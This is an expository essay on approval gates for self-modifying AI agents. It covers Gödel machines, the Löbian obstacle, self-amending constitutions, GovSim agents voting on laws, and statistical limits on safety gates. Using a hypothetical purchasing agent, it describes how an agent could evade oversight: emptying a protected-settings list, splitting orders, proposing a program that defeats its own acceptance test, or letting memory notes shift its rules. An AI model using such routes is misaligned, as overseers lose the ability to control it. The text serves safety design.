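Conservative extension would block some useful changes and might admit harmful ones. It would block a correction that makes the payment software count tax and shipping, because some orders that now pass would then fail. But if the software now stops with an error on any price in euros, the policy might admit an extension that accepts euro orders of any size, because that extension, like the multiplication rule, would change no earlier result.

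The tower has no top level in principle, though a program that runs for a finite time can reach only finitely many levels. The regress ends at the proof checker, which every gate relies on. Amin describes the checker as independent of the system and as the only part anyone has to trust. The tower of changeable policies therefore depends on a fixed core, much as Koch's argument would predict.

The checker checks only whether a proof is correct. It does not assess what the policies should require, so the highest policy that nobody has yet changed is the one its designer wrote. The paper is a short invited contribution with accompanying software, and it leaves open which systems and gates cannot work together at all.

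### A gate that judges its own replacement

The Gödel machine, which may rewrite any part of itself but only on proof of a benefit, does without a tower. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes how this would work:

1. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe the hardware, the starting software, whatever its designers know about the environment, and the utility function.
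2. The searcher tries out small programs that write proofs. They can add to a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as "append this axiom" or "apply this rule of inference", so an invalid step can never get in.
3. An instruction called "check" looks at the last line of the proof. If that line states that switching to a certain new program has higher utility than continuing the search, "check" hands control to the new program. There is no other way to start it.
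4. The new program may then overwrite all the old software, including the searcher, the axioms and "check" itself.

Some of these proofs should be easy. For example, the machine might show that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines will save far more time than the rewrite takes. It only has to prove which utility is larger, without calculating either.

The old gate evaluates a rewrite by its utility over the rest of the machine's life, so a proof that the rewrite is good must already account for every later rewrite it leads to. Schmidhuber says that this collapses all the possible "meta-levels" into one.

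The replacement doesn't have to be a gate. In *2006* (2007), an overview of the history of AI, Schmidhuber allows the machine to make rewrites that destroy its proof searcher. Suppose a purchasing agent of this kind has an axiom that suppliers never change their prices. It could prove that comparing prices and looking for further improvements are both a waste of time, and delete both functions. If prices then rose, it would have no gate left through which to correct itself. The machine's later safety therefore depends entirely on the axioms it started with.

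Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed version, which accepts a change once the machine has proved that the change won't make things worse. This would allow many harmless rewrites, but it would also leave unprotected any rule that doesn't affect the utility function, such as a requirement to keep old invoices that nobody reads.

Practical systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine rely on benchmark scores instead of proofs, and a score gives little information about the versions that come after the one tested. Wang, Piękos and colleagues report in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's benchmark performance and its potential for further self-improvement don't always match. They propose a different measure, inspired by the biological clade, an ancestor together with all its descendants.

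### The Löbian obstacle

A gate that relies on proof has trouble approving a successor that works the same way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff analysed this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it can approve successors that work the way it does.

Suppose gate A accepts an action only if a theory T proves the action safe. T is a set of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic. The action under review is handing over to gate B, which is faster but uses the same theory and acceptance rule. T ⊢ φ means that T proves φ, and □φ is the statement, written in T's language, that T proves φ.

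1. A can read B's code and see that B accepts an action a only with a proof of its safety: T ⊢ accepts(a) → □safe(a).
2. Before handing over, A has to prove that whatever B accepts will be safe: T ⊢ accepts(a) → safe(a).
3. To get from the first statement to the second, A needs T ⊢ □safe(a) → safe(a). In words, T has to prove that if it proves an action safe, the action is safe.
4. Löb's theorem says that if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ. So T can supply the missing link only for actions that it can already prove safe.

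If T supplied the link for every action, it would prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones. A could still check each of B's decisions in advance, but then it would gain nothing from a faster gate.

Löb's theorem is surprising, since it seems harmless for a theory to endorse its own proofs. Suppose that T does prove □φ → φ for some sentence φ. A logician can construct a sentence ψ that amounts to "if T proves ψ, then φ", using much the same trick that lets a program contain its own description. The rest follows:

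1. If T proves ψ, then T proves "if T proves ψ, then φ", because that is what ψ amounts to.
2. If T proves ψ, it can also prove that it does. Combining this with the first step, T proves φ.
3. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T ⊢ □ψ → □φ.
4. By assumption T ⊢ □φ → φ, so T ⊢ □ψ → φ.
5. But □ψ → φ is just ψ again, so T has proved ψ.
6. T can therefore prove □ψ, and from this and step 4 it proves φ.

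The obstacle has several partial workarounds. A stronger theory can prove a weaker one sound, so a gate that uses T plus the assumption that T is sound can approve a gate that uses T alone. But each handover uses up an assumption. A gate that starts with ten, each stating that T plus the earlier assumptions is sound, can approve ten successors in a row, and the last can't approve another gate that uses the same theory.

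Parametric polymorphism leaves the number of remaining assumptions unspecified, as a parameter κ, and uses an argument that holds for any κ. Agents that use this technique can always tile, according to a comment on the LessWrong post *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, but they lose some of their power to prove things. The post was an attempt to extend the technique to infinite ordinals, but its author later found an error in that part. Other variants keep their full power but can lead to procrastination, where each agent proves that its successor will do the job, so none of them ever does it.

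A could also require less of B. It can easily prove that B accepts only actions that T proves safe, and that B will require the same of its own successors. This makes B as trustworthy as A without proving that either is right. But no gate in the series could ever improve its underlying logic.

The obstacle also depends on the demand for proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that it doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he didn't show that such agents do tile. They sketch some first tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. A manager who approves new checking software after a month's trial doesn't meet the obstacle either, because approval based on a trial doesn't require certainty. Löb's theorem limits what a gate can prove about its replacement, but there can still be good evidence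 for trusting the replacement.

### An amendment clause that amends itself

Constitutional lawyers know the same puzzle. Most constitutions contain a clause that says how to amend them, and the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross argued that such a clause can't be used to amend itself. Suber, in *Self-Application*, a chapter of his 1990 book on the problem, simplifies the case to a clause AC.1, under which an amendment is valid if and only if it meets a condition K.1. Suppose K.1 is a three-quarters vote, and the assembly uses it to replace AC.1 with a clause that requires only a simple majority. Ross's argument then looks like this:

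1. An amendment is valid if and only if three quarters of the assembly vote for it.
2. Three quarters voted for the new clause.
3. So the new clause is valid, and an amendment is valid if and only if a simple majority votes for it.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise. That can't happen in a sound argument, so Ross concluded that the new clause can't get its authority from the old one.

Ross also objected to self-reference itself. To find out what "this very statement is false" is about, a reader has to look up "this very statement", which leads back to the same words. As Suber explains the objection in *Paradox of Self-Amendment*, the reader follows an endless path and never arrives at a thing the statement refers to. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that a law can refer to itself indirectly, or as one item among others, without this endless loop. For example, an amendment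 clause that covers the whole constitution refers to many other provisions as well as to itself. Ross eventually narrowed his objection to laws that refer directly to themselves.

The contradiction seems to disappear if the two clauses hold at different times, but Ross's first premise contains no date. Somebody has to add a rule that the old clause holds only until a new one is adopted under it. In software, the old and new rules certainly do hold at different times. If a program overwrites its check at noon, the old check applies until noon and the new one applies afterwards.

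Ross placed an unwritten clause, which nobody can change, above the written constitution. Under this clause, people must obey the existing amending authority until it appoints another, then obey that one, and so on. In a computer, this clause is visible as the code that installs whatever the current gate has accepted, and that code can stay the same however many times the gate is replaced.

Suber replies that Ross mistook legal change for a logical deduction. In *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change*, he contrasts Ross's view with one based on Hart's theory, in which a rule is law because the people concerned accept it as law. If judges and officials start to apply the simple-majority clause, it is in force, whether or not its derivation is logically valid. This account describes legal systems well, but it gives a designer less assurance than Ross's unwritten clause, because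 it puts no limit on what people may come to accept.

Some clauses try to protect others from amendment, which lawyers call entrenchment. Suppose rule R sets the agent's limit at $500, and rule E forbids amending R. If E doesn't also protect itself, the assembly can repeal E and then amend R. The US Constitution may contain a gap of this kind. It forbids any amendment that takes away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent, but it doesn't say that this protection is itself beyond amendment. Lawyers disagree about whether one amendment could repeal the protection and a second could then take away a state's equal vote without its consent.

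According to Suber, a clause that entrenches another does not automatically entrench itself. In *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself*, he gives an example of a clause that entrenches both another rule and itself: "Neither rule R nor this sentence shall be amended."

A settings file can have the same gap:

```
PROTECTED = ["LIMIT"]                # can be emptied first
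PROTECTED = ["LIMIT", "PROTECTED"]   # also protects itself
```

With the first line, the agent can propose an empty list, and once that passes it can propose a new limit. Neither proposal breaks a rule in force when the gate evaluates it. The purchasing program got rid of its check in the same way, by moving to a new kernel. The second line closes this gap, provided the agent can't change the code that reads the list.

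### Agents that vote on their own laws

If a group of agents is the gate, its members decide on rules that apply to them. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested such a group in GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a fishery.

Five agents fish in a lake for up to 12 rounds. Each needs 7 units of fish a round and starves if its catch and savings fall short. The remaining fish double after each round, up to the lake's capacity. At a capacity of 100, the lake can supply 50 units a round, more than the 35 the agents need. In the harshest version the capacity falls to 56, so the lake can supply only 28, enough for four agents.

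After fishing, the agents discuss what to do, and each may propose a law as a short Python program. A law can limit catches, set penalties, move savings or remove a member from the group. A sandbox first runs the law on a copy of the current situation. If the law breaks a basic constraint, for example by creating savings out of nothing, its author sees the error and has two chances to repair it. Laws that pass this test go to a majority vote. An adopted law runs in every later round until the agents repeal or amend it, and the same constraints apply each time.

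The agents can therefore change almost any of their rules, but not the sandbox or the voting rule. Rehm set both from outside, and lists constitutional amendment and other voting thresholds among the factors that might change the results.

When fish were plentiful, lawmaking seemed to help. The share of groups that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75.0%, although the difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. In the harshest version, the share rose only from 0% to 2.5%. Agents in that version proposed 118 laws that removed at least one member in a test run, and passed two of them.

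Letting one agent adopt laws without a vote didn't solve the problem, as 15.0% of groups survived without starvation. The figure was 27.5% with extended reasoning or a well-stocked treasury. But groups with a lone lawmaker also adopted fewer laws than the other groups, so it is hard to say how much the voting rule mattered.

The ballot mattered a great deal. It gave the law's name, its author, a one-sentence summary and its effects in the test run, but not the program itself. The test used only the current situation, so a law that would remove somebody once the fish ran low showed no removal while there were enough fish.

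Rehm took one such law and altered it to see how much this affected the vote. A follow-up varied both the timing of the removal and whether the ballot named the member, with these approval rates:

| | Member named | Member not named |
|---|---|---|
| Removal at once | 9.3% | 15.0% |
| Removal later | 33.0% | 55.0% |

Many of the voters knew about the removal. The summary mentioned it, and in the first round of this experiment two thirds of those voting on the delayed, unnamed version brought it up in their reasons. When Rehm showed them the full program instead of the summary, approval of that version fell from 74.3% to 35.4%, but approval of the immediate version also fell, from 12.3% to 4.2%.

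Part of the difference is reasonable, because a delayed removal may never happen. Of the 66 laws of this kind that groups adopted in the whole study, only 24 came from groups that later removed anyone. Still, a gate that tests a rule only in present conditions will miss its effects in others. The purchasing agent's three-day rule would have no effect in a week when the manager answers promptly. A better test would include a week when the manager is on holiday, and Rehm points out that laws written as code can also be run on hypothetical situations.

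The ballot also didn't show whether a law's comments matched its code. One law's comments described a fair lottery for choosing members, but its code sorted them by how long they had been active. The law would remove four of the five agents, including its author, and it passed by three votes to two. Of the 40 groups that voted on laws in the harshest version without extended reasoning or a stocked treasury, that group was the only one to finish without starvation. The result was good, but voters who saw no code couldn't have compared the comments with the code.

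Agents voted differently on a rule when they had a stake in it. Their removal laws almost never named anyone, and they learned from the test run whom a law would remove. In the harshest version, an agent without extended reasoning voted for its own law 66% of the time if the law would remove only others and 19% of the time if it would remove that agent.

These experiments used one fishery and eight models, with five runs per model in each condition, and all the altered ballots were based on a single law. The agents voted on catches and membership, not on the gate, so the study is better evidence about what voters need to see than about who should be allowed to change a voting rule.

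### People outside the system

On Cardano, a working blockchain, people can vote to change the voting rules. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (Talmon and Elem, 2026) describes its three voting bodies. Holders of the currency choose representatives, whose votes are weighted by the holdings of the people they represent. Operators of the network's computers vote on technical and constitutional matters, and a committee checks whether proposals comply with a written constitution.

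The committee has no vote on its own replacement, since it could use that vote to block its removal. Representatives with 67% of the active voting power and operators with 51% of theirs can together install a new committee, and they can also dismiss the old one first. The representatives can't do this alone because they might appoint a committee that approves everything they want.

Each body thus acts as a gate for changes to another, and none ranks above the others. Representatives with 67% of the voting power can also lower a threshold if the committee agrees. Automatic checks keep some settings within a permitted range, but the three bodies can jointly replace those checks.

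A high threshold also protects less than it appears to. In March 2026, people had delegated only about 15.7% of the circulating currency for voting, so holders of about 10.5% of all circulating currency could supply the necessary 67% of the vote. The 20 largest representatives together controlled 63.6% of the active voting power, just short of the threshold.

Even with a vote in favour, a major software upgrade takes effect only if enough operators install the new version. Otherwise, the old rules continue. For an upgrade in January 2025, the required share was 85% of operators, weighted by the holdings behind them. This is close to Suber's idea of acceptance, since the vote authorises the change but operators put it into force by running the new version.

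The purchasing agent's company has a simpler choice. Its manager is separate from the agent but takes part in the approval process, and the three-day rule would save the manager a good deal of work. The directors have less to gain from the rule. They could ask how many orders went unanswered last year and which of those the manager would have refused, and get the figures from the accounts department instead of the agent.

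## What a gate can guarantee over a long series of changes

Suppose the company replaces the manager with an automatic gate that accepts any rise of up to 20% in the purchasing agent's limit. The first request takes the limit from $500 to $600, and the second takes it to $720. After ten accepted requests, the limit is

500 × 1.2¹⁰ ≈ $3,096

The gate applied its rule correctly to every request, but the limit still rose from $500 to $3,096, about six times what the company had authorised. The gate would have rejected that increase if it had come as a single request.

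### Choosing what to compare a change with

The gate could compare each request with the original $500 instead of the current limit. The limit could then never go above $600, however many requests the agent made. But the gate would also block changes the company wants, such as a rise to $900, which may be sensible if the company opens a second office and prices go up. Someone could reset the reference point from time to time, but if they did so every year out of habit and the limit rose 20% each year, it would still reach $3,096 in ten years.

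Regulators of medical software have the same problem. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied automatic rules for approving updates to diagnostic programs. They call the danger "bio-creep", a term from drug trials, where each newly approved drug may be slightly worse than the last.

In their simulations, an update was acceptable if it raised either the share of sick patients detected or the share of healthy patients cleared, and lowered the other by at most 5 percentage points. A simulated manufacturer then submitted updates that each lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, switching the two each time. Every two updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points. A gate that compared each update with the latest approved version kept accepting them, and the program ended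 up significantly worse on both measures.

Comparing updates with the first approved version has a different weakness. A version can be much worse than its predecessor and still pass because it matches the first one. When the simulated updates improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better, this gate allowed the gains to be lost. Feng and colleagues propose comparing each update with every version approved so far. Apart from statistical errors, the program can then never fall more than 5 points below its best result on either measure. With the alternating updates, however, comparison with the latest version gave the highest average performance.

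This solution needs a measure on which higher is better. A spending limit isn't such a measure, since $600 is neither better nor worse than $500 in itself. If the gate required each new limit to be within 20% of every earlier one, the lowest earlier limit, usually the original, would determine the highest allowed new limit. The company has to choose a ceiling itself, like the $800 ceiling in Zhang and Zhang's scheme, and decide when to revise it.

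### A change that is good only if the gate rejects it

Even a clever gate cannot avoid such compromises in every case. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic gate can accept every good change and no bad ones for all programs if it must always reach a decision.

Their setting is very simple. An agent is a program, and it scores 1 if it outputs 1 when given the input 0. It scores 0 if it outputs anything else or runs forever. Replacing program p with program q is an improvement if q has the higher score. Now suppose that some gate always finishes and is both sound and complete:

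1. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0.
2. Let q be a program that runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with q. If the gate accepts, q outputs 0. If the gate rejects, q outputs 1.
3. The gate always finishes, so q always finishes too.
4. If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no improvement. The gate has accepted a bad change, so it isn't sound.
5. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is an improvement. The gate has rejected a good change, so it isn't complete.

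Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no such gate exists. In the second step, q must give the gate its own source code, and Kleene's theorem guarantees that such a program exists.

A purchasing agent could do something similar by proposing a new ordering program that contains a copy of the company's acceptance test. The program runs the test on itself, then buys from the most expensive supplier if it passes and buys sensibly if it fails.

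Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to Rice's theorem (1953), which says that no program can decide every case of a non-trivial question about what programs do. Their proof adds a specific change, q, that defeats a given gate. They also show that some obvious remedies fail. A gate that makes random choices can't solve the problem, even if it is allowed to be wrong a third of the time. Keeping the gate's code secret makes q harder to find, but q still exists, and a proposer may learn to predict the gate from its past decisions.

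The theorem is about programs, so it doesn't cover a gate that consults a person. People might do better, but a tired manager may do much worse.

It also rules out only gates that are both sound and complete. A gate that rejects everything is sound. A gate that demands proof, like the Gödel machine's, is more useful, but it still misses infinitely many improvements. A program could list every change this gate accepts by going through all possible proofs, but no program can list all the real improvements, since that would sometimes require knowing that the old version runs forever. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, someone could add them and complete the list, which is impossible.

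The Löbian obstacle adds a difficulty with successors that rely on the same proof system. But missing some improvements is acceptable for many purposes. For example, the company could have its gate reject any ordering program that the gate can't fully analyse, including every program that calls the gate.

### What a time limit restores

The proof depends on programs having no time limit, but most real tests have one. Suppose the gate runs each candidate for at most T steps, counts an unfinished run as a failure, and tests at most B candidates, with a time limit for producing each one. Moser and colleagues prove that such a gate can be reliable in a limited sense. It always finishes, accepts a candidate only if it scores higher within the time limit, and finds such a candidate if the B candidates include one.

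The program q no longer causes trouble, because it runs out of time and scores 0. It would have to run the whole gate inside itself, and the gate takes more than T steps because it may run a candidate for T steps.

The guarantee covers only the score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of changes in which this score rises at every step while the true score, without a time limit, falls. Here is their construction with ten tasks:

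| Version | Right and fast | Right but too slow for the test | Wrong | Tested score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each new version speeds up one slow correct answer and gets another one wrong. The gate detects only the faster answer and accepts the version. The last version's tested score equals its true score, so anyone who checked the test then would conclude that the test was accurate.

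Comparing each version with the original, which stopped the $500 limit from drifting, does not help here because every version has a higher tested score than the original. The failure also doesn't require a proposer that tries to deceive anyone. A company that judged printers by their first month's costs could spend years replacing each model with one that cost less in its first month, even if every new model broke down sooner than the last.

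Moser and colleagues suggest using a short time limit for each decision and occasionally repeating the test with a much longer one. In the example, a longer test would show immediately that version 0 was the best. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the proposer learned when the longer tests take place.

### A budget for mistakes

A gate that estimates whether a change is good will sometimes be wrong by chance. If it accepts 1% of bad changes and the agent proposes 100 bad changes, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the error rate stays constant, a mistake becomes almost certain over a long enough series.

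Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate can limit its total risk and still go on accepting improvements. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts the nth change if that change is bad, and let aₙ be the chance that it accepts the change if it is good. Scrivens sets two conditions:

δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite

a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + … is infinite

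Under the finite-risk condition, the expected number of bad changes ever accepted is finite. Under the other condition, the expected number of accepted improvements grows without limit as long as the proposer keeps finding them. A gate with a constant 1% error rate fails the first condition because its total risk is infinite, and a gate that rejects everything fails the second because it accepts no improvements.

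Scrivens then compares two kinds of gate. A classifier measures some features of a change and accepts it if it looks more like the good changes than the bad ones. A verifier accepts a change only if it can prove that the change is safe.

Suppose a classifier gives each change a score. The scores of bad changes follow a bell curve, and the scores of good changes follow the same curve shifted up by one standard deviation. Scrivens calls this shift the separation, here 1. If the gate accepts bad changes with probability δ, the best possible chance of accepting a good one is

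a = Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + 1)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Now let the agent propose a million changes, with a total risk budget of 1. This means that if all the changes were bad, the gate would accept one of them on average. The classifier does best by spreading the budget evenly, so δ is one in a million:

1. To let through only one bad change in a million, the gate must set its threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the average bad change.
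2. The average good change scores one standard deviation higher, so the threshold is 3.75 above it.
3. Only about 87 good changes in a million score that high.

The classifier would therefore accept about 87 improvements on average, even if all million changes were good. The budget isn't especially strict, since if all million changes were bad, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one got through.

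Scrivens gives a figure of 500,000 for a verifier, assuming it can prove half of the good changes safe. The theory doesn't imply this rate, which depends on how large the proposed changes are and what the verifier can prove about them.

### Why the classifier's acceptances dry up

When good and bad changes overlap, lowering δ also lowers a. With a separation of 1, Scrivens's general inequality becomes

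a ≤ 2.72 × δ^(2/3)

If the risk at step n falls as 1/n², then aₙ can be at most 2.72/n^(4/3). These terms add up to less than 10 however long the series is, so on average the gate would accept fewer than ten improvements. Scrivens proves that the average number of accepted improvements also has a limit, though a different one, whenever the risk falls at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1, provided the overlap satisfies some technical conditions.

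An exception arises when the risk falls more slowly. With a schedule such as 1/(n ln² n), starting from the second change, the total risk is still finite, but the chances of accepting good changes can add up to infinity, so some classifiers can meet both conditions. Scrivens acknowledges this, but the companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), still states in its introduction that no classifier can meet both.

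The calculation for a million changes holds for every schedule with the same budget. Progress is slow in any case, since going from 10,000 changes to a million raises the maximum number of accepted improvements only from about 33 to 87.

### Better evidence about each change

The figure of 87 depends heavily on how well the classifier can tell good changes from bad ones. These are the results of Scrivens's formula for other separations, again with a million changes and a budget of 1:

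| Separation | Most good changes accepted, on average |
|---|---|
| 0.091 | About 1.6 |
| 1 | About 87 |
| 2 | About 2,950 |
| 4 | About 226,000 |

A gate can increase the separation by collecting more evidence. If it tests each change 16 times and averages the results, the random noise shrinks to a quarter and the separation rises from 1 to 4, provided the errors are independent. If all 16 tests leave out tax and shipping, averaging them won't reveal the missing cost.

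Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that limiting total error doesn't by itself stop improvement. They show that a gate must eventually stop accepting changes if the strength of evidence about any one change has a fixed limit. A gate that keeps gathering stronger evidence can continue accepting them.

Their own gate divides a total error budget of, say, 5% among all the tests it will ever run. The kth test receives

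0.05 / (k(k + 1))

so the first test may be wrong 2.5% of the time, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. However many tests there are, the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement stays below 5%, provided that each test is valid and the system can't alter the testing procedure.

With a stricter error rate, the gate misses more good changes or requires more testing. For one simulated improvement, with at most 512 observations, the test detected the improvement 29% of the time at an error rate of 5%. At the rate allowed for the tenth test, it did so less than 5% of the time.

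In another experiment, the system adjusted a program for numerical calculation. Quick screening accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs. Wu and colleagues' gate accepted none in 2,000 runs, but it needed about nine times as many evaluations as quick screening. A simpler gate that allowed each test a 5% error rate also made no mistakes, and it needed slightly fewer evaluations than Wu and colleagues' gate. The total budget provides a guarantee that the simpler gate lacks, though it made no visible difference in this experiment.

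Feng and colleagues found a similar drawback in medical software. If a gate has to limit its mistakes over an unlimited period, it uses up its allowance of mistakes and can no longer approve good updates. Their gate therefore counts only mistakes in a recent window, 15 rounds long in the simulations. Older mistakes stop counting, so the gate can keep approving updates, but the total number of mistakes over a long series has no limit. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) adds that methods of this kind control errors only while the data distribution stays the same, so they don't protect against an evaluator that goes out of date.

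The separation of 0.091 in the table is the largest that Scrivens measured in three simulated robot tasks. The classifiers in those tasks examined a controller's parameters, or summaries of them, without running the controller. On another simulated robot, all eighteen classifiers that Scrivens tried let through unsafe changes, including two neural networks that had classified their training examples perfectly. Two other gates, which put each changed controller through the full safety test, were slow but made no mistakes. Their results show that the classifiers did poorly partly because they had so little information.

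### How a verifier can accept changes without risk

Scrivens's verifier can show that a range of changes is safe without testing each one. Suppose a robot passes 30 centimetres from a wall, and turning a dial by one degree can shift its path by at most 10 centimetres. Any turn of less than three degrees is then safe.

For a neural network that controls a robot, let m be the smallest distance between the robot and any obstacle in a fixed set of test scenarios. Let L be the most that its path can shift for each unit of change in the network's parameters. The verifier accepts any change smaller than

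r = m / L

All the accepted networks lie inside a ball of radius r around the original. A change of size s shifts the path by at most L × s, which is less than m whenever s is less than r, so the robot can't reach an obstacle in any of the scenarios.

In one simulation with 240 parameters, m was 0.326 and L was 44.57, which makes r about 0.0073. The verifier accepts at least half of random changes of about 0.00033 to each parameter, but fewer than one in a million changes of about 0.01, the size Scrivens used for most of the classifiers. In the comparison between 500,000 and 87, the verifier's accepted changes are therefore very small, and the number of accepted changes is a poor measure of how much the system improved.

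The comparison also exaggerates how different the two kinds of gate are. The verifier measures one feature of a change, its size, and accepts changes below a threshold, as a classifier might. The theorem doesn't apply to the verifier because no unsafe change is that small, so good and bad changes don't overlap below the threshold. The important difference is whether a gate has found a region that contains only good changes.

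A single ball also limits how far the system can go. In the same simulated task, performance rose by about 3% before the network neared the edge. Scrivens therefore "chains" balls together by having the gate run the full safety check on the new network, calculate a new radius and continue from there. A chain of ten balls raised performance by about 10%.

Chaining avoids the kind of drift that took the limit to $3,096, because each check measures the network against the same obstacles rather than against the previous network. The network can still use up its safety margin. In that run, the margin fell from 0.357 to 0.050 as the robot learned to pass closer to the obstacles, and the balls became smaller.

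The guarantee also depends on L. In the chained runs, Scrivens estimated L by testing small changes and adding a safety factor. In one of five runs on a robot-arm task with obstacles, the gate accepted 6 unsafe changes in 400 checks. Scrivens also calculated values of L that are certain to be high enough, for networks with up to 17,408 parameters. For the largest network, using this value shrank the radius from 0.0238 to 0.00003, so a proof permitted only changes hundreds of times smaller.

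### What the tests on language models show

Scrivens tested the verifier on GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The changes affected only 147,456 added parameters. All 50 random changes tested inside the ball were safe. The estimated acceptance rate was 35%, below the 50% assumed in the comparison with classifiers.

Fifty is a small number, since a gate that let through an unsafe change 5% of the time would still pass such a test about 8% of the time. The value of L was again an estimate, and it hardly affected the test because Scrivens capped the radius at half the size of the original parameters. The cap made the radius 2.53, whereas m/L is about 97 with Scrivens's numbers. The result shows that fairly small changes did no harm, which is weak evidence for the formula.

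The definition of "safe" was also narrow. A changed model counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice the original value. A model could meet this definition and still give instructions for making a bomb. The verifier also rejects safe changes, since 92 of the 100 changes that Scrivens tried outside the ball were safe by the same definition.

A larger experiment shows how much depends on the property being checked. Scrivens trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7.6-billion-parameter model, for 200 steps. Most steps stayed inside the current ball, and the rest triggered a safety check. When the check used 10 harmful prompts, the model passed every time. In a repeat with 50 prompts, it failed 20 of 49 checks, and the final model also counted as unsafe. Scrivens points out that the ball accepted about three quarters of the steps in both cases, so the mechanism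 works with either check. But a verifier can only carry forward what the check establishes, and someone has to decide what belongs in the check.

### Rejecting more to stay safe

A gate can always become sound by rejecting more changes, so neither Moser and colleagues nor Scrivens shows that safe gating is impossible. The difficulty is keeping enough of the good changes. One of Scrivens's classifiers retrained itself as new examples came in, and after step 42 it rejected everything, which made it perfectly safe from then on but useless.

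How much a gate can guarantee depends on the kind of change. A request to raise the purchasing agent's limit contains a single number, which the gate can compare with an $800 ceiling. The comparison always finishes, and no number is both above and below the ceiling, so neither impossibility result applies. The gate can enforce this rule a million times without a mistake, but it doesn't check whether $800 is still the right amount.

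A new program for ranking suppliers is much harder to judge, because its value depends on how it handles future orders. The company could give the program a long trial, limit its spending, or leave the decision to the manager. If the company accepts the program, it can repeat its most important checks after every later change, as Soni did with each release of Antahkarana, though passing them doesn't prove that the next change will be safe.

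## How the rules in force can change without passing the gate

Repeating checks after every change works only if someone knows a change has happened. Suppose the purchasing agent keeps notes on its work and one day writes, "Approval takes a day. Split large orders." From then on, it buys $900 of toner as two $450 orders. The settings file still contains the $500 limit, and nobody has submitted a change to the gate, but the rule in force now lets the agent spend $900 without approval.

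A gate checks only what someone submits to it. The agent's behaviour can change without any submission because of notes in its memory, an evaluator that no longer measures the right thing, a new model that takes over the agent's job, or a manager who has stopped reading the requests.

### Memory and self-description

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) divides an AI agent into five layers that can change. Pretraining gives the model its general abilities, and post-training shapes its default behaviour, such as what it refuses to do. The other three are the files that describe the agent's role and character, the agent's memory, and any further changes to the model's weights during use.

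These layers differ in how easily people can supervise them. Anyone can compare two versions of a self-description line by line. People can also read an agent's memory, but it is harder to tell what effect a stored note will have. Changes to the weights are almost impossible to interpret except by watching what the model does. Tallam combines these differences into a score for how hard a layer is to govern:

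g = μ × c × (1 − r) / (o + 0.05)

Here μ is how often the layer changes, c is how strongly it affects later behaviour, r is how easily people can reverse a change, and o is how easily they can observe one. Each runs from 0 to 1. These are Tallam's values for the last three layers:

| Layer | μ | c | r | o | Score g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
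| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Weights | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

Tallam chose the values for illustration and didn't measure them. They show why a company might supervise the wrong layer. The self-description changes most often and is the easiest to check, but the memory is much harder to govern.

The layers also affect each other, which produces what Tallam calls a ratchet. Suppose the company tells the purchasing agent to act more decisively, and the agent spends a month taking notes that reflect that instruction. If the company then restores the old description, the notes remain. The longer the company waits, the more notes accumulate and the less the restoration achieves.

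Tallam tested this with GPT-4.1 mini on five difficult decisions, such as whether to install a security patch when some information is missing. The original description told the model to be careful and acknowledge uncertainty, while the edited one told it to be brief and decisive. During a training phase under the edited description, users repeatedly expressed a preference for speed and confidence, and the agent decided which of these exchanges to store. Another model, GPT-4.1, then scored its answers to the five decisions:

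| Condition | Decisive style | Fit with current description |
|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memory | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memory | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with memory | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memory kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The share of the change that survived the restoration was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

This is a small test of one model family, and it doesn't show that the edited description caused the lasting change. The stored exchanges recorded what users had asked for, so a model that kept answering quickly may have been following their wishes. Separating these explanations would have required an agent that met the same users under the original description.

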